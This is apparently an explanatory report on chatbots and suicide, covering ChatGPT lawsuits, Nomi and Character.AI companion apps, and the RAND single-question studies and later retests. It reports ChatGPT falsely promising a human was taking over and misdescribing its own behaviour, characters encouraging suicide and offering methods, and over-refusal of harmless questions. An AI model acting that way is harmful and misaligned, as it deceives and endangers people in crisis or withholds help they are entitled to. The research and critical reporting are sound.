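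His question at 2:06 may have been the best chance that night to help him. People in a suicidal crisis are often ambivalent, and someone who asks why he is delaying gives a listener a reason to explore what is holding him back. ChatGPT instead presented the delay as part of a good ending. The lawyers emphasise a different exchange, in which they say Zane tried to talk himself out of suicide by mentioning his brother's graduation and ChatGPT told him this was not a good reason to live. Their account does not quite match the log, in which Zane says only that he will miss the graduation and ChatGPT gives the still terrible answer that missing it would not be a failure.

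In the legal claims at the end of the complaint, the lawyers say that GPT-4o gave Zane detailed suicide instructions, but the log of his last conversation contains none, and their chronology of the earlier months quotes none. They also refer to Zane, who was 23, as a minor in the same pages, so some of the wording may have come from another case. On the published evidence, ChatGPT harmed Zane by encouraging him and failing to get him help, so even a perfect filter for method information would have changed very little that night.

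### "I'm letting a human take over"

Between 4:08 and 4:10 a.m., ChatGPT told Zane five times that it was letting a human take over, "someone trained to support you through moments like this", and asked him to wait. Only the second message included a helpline number. No person joined the conversation. When Zane wrote again, ChatGPT answered within two seconds, and its sixth reply went back to praising him.

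ChatGPT had sent him the same message in early July, after he wrote that he might give himself permission not to exist. When he asked then whether it could really do this, ChatGPT replied that it could not, and that the message "pops up automatically" when a conversation gets heavy. Kuznia and colleagues report the same exchange from the logs and note that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT does not appear to have had any such feature.

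Even that explanation may have been wrong. The five messages on the last night use nearly identical words, which suggests a fixed template or a response learned in training. But their punctuation differs, and one is in bold with the helpline added, which would be odd for an automatic notice. The model may have generated each message itself and then, in July, explained the first by describing a mechanism that didn't exist. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle this.

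The trigger was also unreliable. Zane's message at 4:11 was almost word for word the one he had sent at 3:59, and ChatGPT answered both with praise. It answered the versions he sent in between, some of which differed only by a short added phrase, by promising a human. Kuznia and colleagues describe the last message as copied and pasted. He may instead have been editing one message repeatedly, which ChatGPT allows. In that case, the model would not have had the earlier versions or its own five warnings in its context when it wrote the last reply. Either way, once ChatGPT had treated him as being in immediate danger, its safety response should not have depended on the next message triggering it again.

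### Joshua Enneking

Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025, and his mother, Karen Enneking, is suing OpenAI and Sam Altman. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by lawyers who represent her, describes months of conversations in which ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions on how to obtain a means of suicide and make sure it was lethal. The published record in Zane's case contains no specific allegation about method information.

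They also say ChatGPT told him that if he gave comprehensive details of an imminent plan, the chat would be escalated so that the police could intervene. On the day he died, he spent hours giving it details of that kind, but nobody came.

Tech Justice Law calls this "a clear cry for help" and says Joshua was doing exactly what he had been told would bring someone to save him. That is a natural reading, although people also ask when a chatbot reports its users because they want to avoid being reported. Joshua's hours of disclosure fit the lawyers' reading better, since someone trying to avoid a report would have had no reason to supply the details.

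The lawyers' summary only paraphrases ChatGPT's statement. The exact words matter because "a reviewer may look at this" is a much weaker promise than "the police will come". The lawyers also say that OpenAI had no human review system, which is hard to reconcile with the Pulitzer Center's description of a small team reading disturbing chats. OpenAI's own account does support the lawyers' point about the police. In the month Joshua died, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

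### Hours, months and single messages

Both men's last conversations lasted hours and followed months of earlier ones. A safety system that checks one message at a time would have handled some parts of this evidence better than others.

It should have caught the most dangerous moments. Zane wrote plainly that he had prepared farewell notes, that he had the means with him and that he had intended to die the previous night. Those statements can be understood without any context, as can the detailed plans that Joshua is said to have disclosed on his last day. The product failed in how it responded to these obvious signals, and a better memory would not have fixed that.

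Other evidence consisted of session-level signals:

- Zane tied his plan to a countdown and gave updates through the night. An update on its own was just a number and a joke, but the sequence showed how much time was left.
- He had been withdrawing from his family since early June. A single message about an unanswered call looks like an ordinary family quarrel, while six weeks of them, with a police check in the middle, look like a person losing contact with everyone who might notice.
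- Joshua's question about when chats are reported could have come from anyone curious about privacy. It takes on a different meaning once he starts supplying the very details that he was told would bring help.

Fiction made Zane's messages harder to interpret. He and ChatGPT had written adventure stories about a character based on him, and on the last night he moved between the character's death and his own. A filter that scored only the story messages might reasonably have let them through, because novelists regularly write such scenes. Although context often makes an alarming message look innocent, here the rest of the conversation made it clear that the story messages were a sign of danger.

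In the final conversation, ChatGPT was already replying badly at 11:40 p.m., less than four minutes in, which does not fit the usual picture of drift. Whatever changed its behaviour had happened earlier and carried over into the new session. Restarting long conversations, or checking them more closely after a certain number of turns, would have come too late for the first warning signs.

### Why a false promise of help is a separate failure

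A chatbot can refuse every request for method information and still falsely tell someone that a person is on the way. Method information makes an attempt easier or more lethal. A false promise of help can also do harm, because someone who believes a counsellor is about to join the conversation has a reason to stay and wait instead of looking for real help. ChatGPT asked Zane to stay and wait, and four of the five messages gave him no other way to reach anyone.

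The promise is especially damaging because it describes what should have happened. An expert at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health told NPR that someone with suicidal intent needs to be connected to a human "who's trained in suicide risk assessment" and can get them into care. A user who receives the promise may believe that this has happened.

A broken promise also affects what the person believes next. Zane had tested the message in July and learned that no person was behind it, so he had little reason to trust it three weeks later. If the lawyers are right about Joshua, he spent his last hours asking for help in a way he had been told would work. No one can know how he understood the silence, but someone in his position could easily conclude that people had read his messages and decided not to come.

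An honest message could have asked Zane to wait while he called 988, which would have kept any benefit of waiting and also connected him to a real person. A false promise that help is coming may also lead a person to put off an attempt until the crisis has passed, but only for as long as the person believes it.

Ordinary safety checks are poorly suited to catching this kind of statement. A filter for method information would not flag it, and a reviewer grading tone might score it highly because it is warm, acknowledges the danger and mentions trained support. The reviewer has to know what the product can do to see that the statement is false. This should also be one of the easier failures to fix, since a company knows whether it has people available to take over a conversation and does not have to judge anyone's state of mind. It can build the handover or train the model never to claim one.

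The remedies the Shamblins seek do not address the problem directly. According to The Lanier Law Firm, they want the court to make OpenAI end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods, refuse questions about methods in a way users cannot get around, and notify emergency contacts when users express suicidal ideation. Ending the conversation would have stopped the encouragement but left Zane alone with his plan. Notification is the closest to what ChatGPT falsely promised, and it might have mattered here. Zane's parents had sent help once before on much weaker evidence, and an alert when he mentioned his notes at 12:03 a.m. would have left about four hours to find him.

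### OpenAI's response and the 2026 suit

OpenAI told Kuznia and colleagues that Zane's death was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was reviewing "today's filings". It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better, de-escalate conversations and guide people toward real-world support. The statement did not address the promise of a human. The plural "filings" suggests that OpenAI was responding to all the suits brought that day, and it does not appear to have answered the Enneking allegations separately.

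No court has tested either family's claims. OpenAI could use parts of the log and the complaint to argue, as it did against the Raines, that the death had other causes. Zane described a suicidal crisis in high school, and according to the complaint, he was taking antidepressants. His family's lawyers cite his remark that he had been using AI from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m., but in the log he says he spent those hours on another chat site.

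A later case helps only a little in judging how often this happens. In June 2026 Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of Alice Carrier. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death, all of which also appear in the two earlier suits. It leaves out their claim that OpenAI deliberately aided and encouraged a suicide. The later suit therefore repeats the theory that the product was unsafe, but the same claims can rest on very different conversations, so the list is not evidence that ChatGPT made another false promise.

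The evidence for that specific failure is two conversations in Zane's account, which a reader can largely check, and one summary by lawyers of what happened to Joshua. The cases are also not independent samples, because Tech Justice Law is involved in all three and lawyers choose which clients to represent and which facts to emphasise. OpenAI could find out how common the failure is much more easily than any court could. The promise came in almost the same words every time, so the company could search its stored conversations for those words and count how many other users ChatGPT told to wait for a human.

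## Companion apps: Nomi and Character.AI

Companion apps are chatbots built around a character, such as a girlfriend, a therapist or a figure from a film, that keeps its name and personality between sessions. ChatGPT took more than a year to start greeting Zane Shamblin like an old friend, but companion apps offer that kind of relationship from the first message. They use the same kind of language model as ChatGPT. The software gives the model a description of the character and some stored facts about the user, and the model writes what the character would say next.

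Much of the conversation is role-play, in which the user and the model write a story together and the model stays in character. Long-term memory lets the character bring up things the user confided weeks earlier. Some apps also let the character send the first message, so unlike an ordinary chatbot, it can restart a conversation the user has left.

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) reported an early case, in which a Belgian man who was very anxious about climate change died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. According to The Markup (2023), chat logs reviewed by La Libre showed that he came to believe Eliza could solve the climate crisis, and that it encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow is convinced that he would still be alive without these conversations. Newspaper extracts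 can't establish whether she is right, but the danger they describe is a character that agreed with him inside a shared fantasy. They don't mention information about suicide methods.

### Nomi's two characters

Nomi is a small app from Glimpse AI. Its users choose the type of relationship they want and the character's traits and interests. *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself* (Guo, 2025), an article in MIT Technology Review, describes what happened to Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota who was not suicidal. Nowatzki pushes chatbots into absurd situations to test their limits and performs readings of his conversations with them.

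A man had been talking to a Nomi character named Erin for five months when, in late January 2025, the role-play turned to his death. The chatbot told him to end his life and gave him information about methods. When he asked for specifics, it compared several options, and when he expressed doubt, it encouraged him to go ahead.

The strange plot he had built with Erin might have explained this, so in early February he tried again with a new character, Crystal, using the default settings. He wrote about despair and suicidal thoughts, and by his account Crystal recommended methods within six prompts. He had also switched on a feature that lets characters write first, and the next day he found two messages from Crystal approving of his supposed plan and telling him not to hesitate.

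Crystal's replies make it hard to attribute the failures to the plot or the length of the relationship. Crystal failed almost at once, whereas Erin's behaviour had five months to drift. The unprompted messages may be the most dangerous part of the account, because suicidal crises are often brief and one could reach someone just as the worst was passing.

Two conversations with one man who was looking for failures can't show how often Nomi's characters behave this way. But Guo also found that several users had raised similar concerns on the company's Discord forum, as early as 2023. One wrote that a character had agreed to a suicide pact, then told the user not to go through with it.

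### The objection to "censorship"

Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a message about the 988 helpline with every reply. A support specialist answered that the company cared about suicide awareness but did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". A representative later wrote to Guo that "simple word blocks" and blind refusals to discuss sensitive topics have severe consequences of their own, and that the company preferred to teach its AI to listen and to care about the user.

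The practical defence has some force, because a word block cannot distinguish someone planning to die from someone grieving for a friend. Ending the conversation also risks abandoning someone in crisis, and that risk may be greater on a companion app, because some of its users have few others to tell. 404 Media describes a study with glowing findings about the use of Replika, a rival app, as a mental health tool, which suggests that these conversations can help. The study acknowledged that Replika was not focused on therapy at the time, and the company has since used the results to promote itself.

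But this objection is to refusing to talk about suicide. Erin could have kept talking, as ChatGPT is supposed to under OpenAI's rules, without comparing methods or urging Nowatzki on. The objection therefore counts against the hard stop he asked for but hardly affects his second request. Replika already sends a helpline link when a user seems suicidal, so a companion app can offer one without banning the subject.

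The appeal to the AI's "thoughts" is much weaker. Glimpse AI says it trains its characters to be caring, so it already shapes what they say. Meetali Jain, a lawyer who was suing Character.AI at the time, told Guo that Glimpse AI was calling guardrails censorship. Jonathan May, who builds empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, called it "irresponsible" to ascribe a self to a model. Even if an AI might have interests of its own, it is hard to explain why they would include giving method information to a suicidal person.

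The representative also suggested that malicious users might get around the characters' "natural prosocial instincts". That reasonably describes what Nowatzki did with Erin, but with Crystal he used the default settings and wrote the kind of message a person in crisis might send. A safeguard that fails there will also fail people who are not trying to get around it. Glimpse AI did not tell Guo whether it had changed anything in response.

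### Sewell Setzer

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, the most popular companion app, since April 2023. The app lets anyone create a character, and Sewell had become attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

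The lawsuit is mainly about that attachment. Garcia's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2024) brought claims including product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the family, says that characters sent Sewell romantic messages and that one urged him to stay loyal by not engaging with other women. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the lawyers allege, no meaningful safeguard activated and the character repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide. A filter for method information would have blocked the worst of Erin's replies to Nowatzki but little of the conduct alleged here.

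The character was not always harmful. The Week's *Teen suicide puts AI chatbots in the hot seat* quotes a New York Times description of it as a "judgment-free sounding board" that gave good advice and "rarely broke character". These qualities help explain why a lonely teenager would return to it, and why its encouragement might influence them more than a stranger's.

Adults noticed that Sewell was struggling but did not know why. According to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary for law students, a therapist who had not heard about the app attributed his problems to social media. His parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and returned to the character for one last conversation before he died.

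### How role-play defeats a literal safeguard

Character Technologies argued in court that "suicide was not mentioned" in that last conversation. Jain told Guo that this "flies in the face of how humans talk", because people can understand what someone means without hearing the word. Whatever its legal merit, the company's argument shows how a filter for explicit statements can miss a suicidal message. The last exchange was about a reunion with the character, which is ordinary in a love story but can mean something else from a boy who has already told the character that he is thinking about suicide. This is a session-level signal because his earlier disclosure is what distinguishes the two meanings.

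Role-play also causes the opposite error, false alarms. Characters die, grieve and threaten suicide, so a filter that reacts to literal statements will interrupt much harmless fiction. Changing the filter's threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs other evidence, such as the user's age, what the user has said outside the story, or the user's answer to a direct question.

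Recognising the danger may still not be enough to make a chatbot stop. Nowatzki told Erin outright that he was talking about killing himself, and it carried on. A model playing a devoted partner in a tragic story tends to write whatever suits the scene, and a refusal would break it. Nowatzki called the chatbot a "'yes-and' machine", after the rule in improvised theatre that performers accept whatever their partner offers. This resembles sycophancy, and the story further encourages the model to agree.

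A safeguard for role-play therefore has to work outside the story, because the user may take a helpline number from the character as another line of dialogue. The app could pause the character, ask in a clearly different voice whether the user is safe, and show where to find help. Someone who depends on the character might feel abandoned when it disappears, so the pause would need to lead to a person or at least to a supportive reply. This proposal is based on a few conversations and would need an experiment to show whether people in crisis respond better to it.

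### The speech ruling and the settlement

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit on First Amendment grounds. It argued that courts have consistently rejected negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech in other media, including speech that allegedly caused a minor's suicide. It also argued that the changes Garcia wanted would violate its users' right to receive speech.

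On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She declined to decide in the company's favour at an early stage, which left it free to try again with a better argument. Her ruling was therefore narrower than Courthouse News's summary, which said she had decided that language models are not speech. Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, says the company lost "at least for now".

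Conway did dismiss Garcia's claim that the defendants intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Legal Newsline. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order contains no finding about what the app did to Sewell. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider Google's evidence about how it responded to safety concerns its employees raised in 2021.

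Free-speech advocates criticised the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* complains of "only a cursory analysis" of the constitutional issues, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the result unfortunate. Their concern is reasonable, because a court that treated interactive fiction as unprotected could expose a wide range of harmless writing to lawsuits. But Garcia could accept that the character's sentences are speech and still object to the product's design, such as the lack of a safeguard that responds when a child discloses suicidal thoughts. Her complaint about attachment is harder to separate into speech and design, because the attachment formed through those sentences.

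Garcia reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026. ABC 17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death, and Conway's order did not resolve the speech question.

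### After the ban on open-ended chat for minors

By then, Character.AI had already changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first and less in the following weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to let teenagers make videos and stories with the characters instead. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* explains that the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools to identify minors. If the company estimates a teenager's age correctly, the ban removes the need to interpret their role-play, but it does not protect adults like the man in Belgium.

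There is little evidence from since then. In October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general released an unredacted version of a lawsuit alleging that Character.AI's characters had encouraged users to harm or kill themselves. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. The examples date from 2025, and none that Horwitz describes clearly comes from after the ban. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour. That is mildly encouraging, but one journalist's test is weak evidence of how a familiar character would respond after months of role-play.

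California and other states now have laws on companion chatbots, but Character.AI adopted its ban voluntarily. The company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell its business. Two days later, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that its restrictions on minors were incomplete and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

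On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The buyer plans to keep the platform running and says it will maintain the existing safety standards. A bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If the court approves it, existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. That exclusion also depends on the age checks, so the account of a 15-year-old whom the company has classified as an adult would presumably transfer with its characters and chats.

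## Tests of single questions: the RAND study and its successors

The best-documented conversations in the lawsuits ended in a death. They cannot show how often chatbots give out method information, because families do not sue when a chatbot's refusal helps prevent a death. An experiment can measure this by putting the same questions to several chatbots many times and counting the answers. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research nonprofit, and ten colleagues. The journal *Psychiatric Services* published it on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI.

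### How the RAND team rated and asked its questions

The team wrote 30 questions. Some asked about statistics or policy, some asked about suicide attempts, including how lethal or accessible different methods are, and some asked for help with suicidal thoughts. Thirteen psychiatrists and clinical psychologists then scored each question from 1 to 5. The scale measured the "perceived risk that a response may be used to enable suicide" rather than for other purposes, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Based on average scores, six questions were very high risk, five high, ten medium, five low and four very low.

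The clinicians rated questions by what someone could do with an answer, not by how much danger the person asking was in. They rated a request for advice from someone who says they are having suicidal thoughts as medium risk. That person may be in serious trouble, but they need a direct answer.

According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the researchers ran the test in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model each question 100 times, because a language model's answers to the same question can vary. They used application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers build a model into their own software. The models ran without most of the protections in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps, although people usually cite the results as findings about those apps.

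According to *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025), two members of the team then read all 9,000 replies. They called a reply direct if it answered the question with specific information, and nondirect if the model refused, deflected or gave only generalities.

### Errors in both directions

None of the models gave a direct answer to any very-high-risk question in 1,800 attempts. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question, while Gemini answered them only 25% of the time.

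The problems arose between these extremes, where ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. These are averages over only five questions, and the responses to each question were close to all or nothing. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming'* reports that Gemini's 20% came from one question, so it must have answered that question every time and the other four never. ChatGPT's 78% came from four questions, so it answered those about 98% of the time.

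ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions that compare how likely different methods are to kill, which particularly concerned the RAND team. Such comparisons are method information that could undercut means restriction. Live Science found that ordinary search engines could return similar information, although how readily they did so varied. This gives some support to the sceptic's view that a refusal changes little.

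The opposite error is over-refusal, or declining a harmless or helpful request. Gemini often refused to give basic statistics about suicide. ChatGPT's refusals were more worrying, because it frequently declined to name online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Petrova notes that when it did refer people to a helpline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988. ChatGPT answered 73% of low-risk questions directly, slightly less than its rate for high-risk ones. The difference of 25 replies out of 500 is too small to mean much, but a model that distinguished the two levels properly would answer low-risk questions directly much more often than high-risk ones.

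Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report the statistical version of this result in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*. The odds of a direct answer to a low-, medium- or high-risk question did not differ significantly from the odds for a very-low-risk one. However, the study was poorly suited to detecting such differences because its 9,000 replies came from only 30 questions, and repeating a question 100 times does not make it more representative of its risk level. The differences between models are more reliable because every model was given the same questions. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

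Gemini gave fewer dangerous answers than its rivals mainly because it avoided the whole subject, so a low rate of dangerous answers is not enough to call a model safe. Petrova adds that a model may refuse a question because it contains a particular word, without recognizing why the question is risky. That would explain why models refuse some harmless questions that contain alarming words and answer some dangerous ones that don't.

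### The same questions in 2026

All three models have since been replaced, and reporters soon found that other versions did not match their perfect score on the most dangerous questions. When Live Science tried some of the questions in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered a very-high-risk one and offered no sources of support. ChatGPT gave a detailed answer to another during a short conversation. Its software removed the question as a possible breach of policy but let the answer through. These few attempts can't establish a failure rate, but the ChatGPT case shows that a filter can flag a dangerous question without blocking the answer.

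Several members of the original team, including McBain, took part in a much larger retest, published as *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Between 9 and 11 March 2026, the researchers put the same 30 questions to five models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model every question 100 times through the API and 100 times through the consumer website, collecting 30,000 replies in total. GPT-4o mini classified the replies as direct or nondirect, and its labels matched those of human coders for 96% of a sample of 300.

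The table gives the percentage of direct answers. The 2024 figures come from the original RAND study, which did not include Grok or Llama.

| Chatbot | Very high risk, API 2024 | Very high risk, API 2026 | Very high risk, app 2026 | High risk, API 2024 | High risk, API 2026 | High risk, app 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0.2 | 6 | 78 | 61 | 41 |
| Claude | 0 | 48 | 0 | 69 | 95 | 61 |
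| Gemini | 0 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| Grok | – | 43 | 3 | – | 99 | 18 |
| Llama | – | 17 | 0.2 | – | 80 | 38 |

Over-refusal of low-risk questions has nearly disappeared. Through the API, Gemini went from answering a quarter of the very-low-risk questions to all of them, and ChatGPT went from 73% of the low-risk questions to 100%. The exception is Grok's app, which never directly answered two requests for advice about suicidal thoughts in 200 attempts and answered a request for online resources only 53% of the time. The same model answered all three every time through the API, so the refusals probably came from something xAI had added to the app. Users may still have received a link to a support organisation, because the researchers counted such refusals as nondirect too.

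Through the API, ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions less often than its predecessor had, but Claude and Gemini answered them more often, and both now answered some of the very-high-risk questions that their predecessors had always refused. Training a model to refuse less often may also make it refuse fewer of the questions it should refuse. The comparison cannot establish that, because the companies changed much else between versions and the models were not of equivalent size. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was a larger model in its range than a Flash model.

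Results also differed sharply among the six very-high-risk questions. Three of them received 3 direct answers in 3,000 attempts across all the models and both kinds of access. Nearly all the failures came from the other three, and one of those accounted for most of the failures in the apps. The models seem better at recognising the most obvious requests than at judging what an answer could be used for.

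For most of the chatbots, the app was much safer than the API. Claude, the clearest case, answered almost half of the very-high-risk questions through the API and none in 600 attempts through the app. This matters because other companies build products on the API, including mental health services and games for teenagers, and their users may not have the original app's protections. Cantor and colleagues tested the API models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They think products with their own system prompts probably fall between the two sets of results.

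Gemini was an exception to this pattern, as its app answered more high-risk questions than its API did. The reason is unclear. Outsiders often cannot tell which layer causes such a difference. Anthropic and xAI publish their chatbots' system prompts, but OpenAI and Meta do not.

In the apps, 74% of direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions also referred the user to a crisis line or a professional. ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine both direct answers and referrals.

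A company's models can handle these questions worse in one release and better in the next, so the 2026 figures are not simply the latest point on a steady trend. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) asked three earlier OpenAI models the same questions through the API. GPT-5 answered 34% of the high-risk questions directly, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%. GPT-5.1 also answered one very-high-risk question 81 times out of 100, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 never answered it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since March, so even Cantor and colleagues' results now describe older products.

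The two teams also got different results for Gemini 3 Flash. Stamatis and colleagues found that it answered none of the high-risk questions through the API and only 53% of the very-low-risk ones, whereas Cantor and colleagues found 65% and 100%. Both teams used the same 30 questions, no system prompt, and the same setting for randomness. Stamatis and colleagues also reported unusually low scores for models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, even on plain statistical questions, and they added all three models in a later revision of their study. This suggests that they queried or graded these models differently.

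### Twenty thousand real conversations

Staged questions can't show how often dangerous moments arise in ordinary use, so Stamatis and colleagues also examined real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also supported a fifth author's research. This is a strong reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, but that will be difficult because the conversations have to stay private.

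The team randomly sampled 10,000 sessions each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model read each session four times and judged whether it contained suicidal ideation or self-harm without suicidal intent. Ash already had a classifier that displays a banner with crisis resources. When the language model flagged a session that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read it to check whether Ash itself had given the user crisis resources, and a third settled any disagreement.

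| Sessions | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier, then confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In September, the team flagged a session if one of four readings was positive, which produced more flagged sessions than the psychologists could keep up with. In December, the team required three positive readings, so the drop in flagged sessions does not mean that users were better off.

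All three failures involved self-harm, and the psychologists found no session with suicidal ideation in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources. In one of the three, the user promised to contact another person, but Ash gave no helpline number. In another, Ash calmed a user who wanted to hurt themselves, and the user later left grateful feedback.

The result is good evidence for having more than one layer. If every session the classifier flagged was a real case, it missed 80 out of 536, or about one in seven. Ash's replies covered 77 of those 80. In one conversation, a user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for different levels of risk. The classifier did not flag later messages written only in the code, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. This signal was session-level because the later messages could not be understood without the earlier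 explanation.

The headline failure rate is less informative. Stamatis and colleagues report it as 0.38%, or 3 out of 800, but those 800 include 264 sessions in which the psychologists found no risk. The study defines its main measure as the share of confirmed sessions without crisis resources. Read literally, that definition gives 3 out of 80, or about 4%, which overstates the rate because it leaves out everyone the classifier had already helped. Including them gives 3 out of 536, or 0.6%.

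None of these figures includes sessions that both the judge and the classifier missed, so Stamatis and colleagues called 0.38% a lower bound in the first version of the study, published in January 2026. For the revised version, psychologists read a random 600 of the 20,000 sessions without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found six with suicidal ideation or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The team concludes that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. That is a reasonable upper limit for conversations in general, but the sample is too small to show how often Ash fails people at risk, since six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

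### Why real use may look safer than staged tests

The difference arises partly because only about 1% of the randomly chosen sessions involved any suicidal ideation or self-harm. A chatbot that failed in one of every ten such sessions would fail in only one of every thousand sessions overall. The same chatbot would look far worse in a staged test, which consists almost entirely of difficult cases.

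The people are also different. Someone who opens a mental health app is likely to want support, and those who agree to share their conversations may trust the app more than most users do. A person who wants method information has little reason to choose Ash. Researchers, by contrast, write questions to find where a model fails. The lack of suicide-related failures in the audit is therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT, which people use for many purposes.

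Ash also had an easier standard to meet. The psychologists checked whether replies included crisis resources, but not whether they included method information, so a reply with both would have passed. The audit covered the complete product, including its classifier and banner, while the team ran the staged tests on models alone.

Ash did better than the general-purpose models on those staged tests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had written prompts about suicide and self-harm. A language model classified 0.4% of Ash's replies to these prompts as harmful, compared with 8% to 44% for six general-purpose models. After one follow-up message intended to get past a refusal, Ash's rate rose to 10%.

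Ash answered none of the high-risk RAND questions directly, which looks safe, but it also gave direct answers to only 27% of the low-risk questions and 5% of the very-low-risk ones. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this may be indiscriminate avoidance. It may also be sensible for a therapy app to ask why someone wants a statistic before giving it, and a count of direct answers doesn't distinguish this from avoidance.

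### What a single-question score measures

The RAND score estimates how often a particular version of a model gives a substantive answer to a fixed question from a user with no conversation history. The test is therefore easy to repeat, and repeating it let researchers see over-refusal fade and other problems return. It is well suited to checking for regressions, and a company could run it on every release.

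Whether a reply is "direct" is a poor measure of harm, because the label covers both a comparison of lethality and, in one of Cantor and colleagues' examples, a reply to a question about access that only tells the user to see a doctor. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) uses a finer scheme. A language model sorts replies into explicit refusals, deferrals to someone else, generic replies, real engagement and failures to respond. It then checks each reply separately for 29 faults, such as inattention, stigma and uncritical agreement. Under this scheme, a direct answer can count as a better reply than a polite refusal.

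The clinicians' ratings are also uncertain. The researchers averaged scores from thirteen people, which may make the risk levels look more settled than they are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of how experts rate mental health safety, attributes their disagreements to differences in professional philosophy and calls averaged labels "arithmetic compromises". For example, a medium rating would misrepresent both groups if half the clinicians thought a question deserved a frank answer and half thought it deserved a refusal.

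A score for withholding information also doesn't measure whether a chatbot notices that someone is in danger and helps. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a study of 29 commercial mental health chatbots in which none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. In another study, three models underestimated the risk to the veterans in the most acute danger and overestimated it for those in the least, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every one of them. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond much better when simulated teenagers state the danger openly, but researchers still find serious failures when the signs are indirect.

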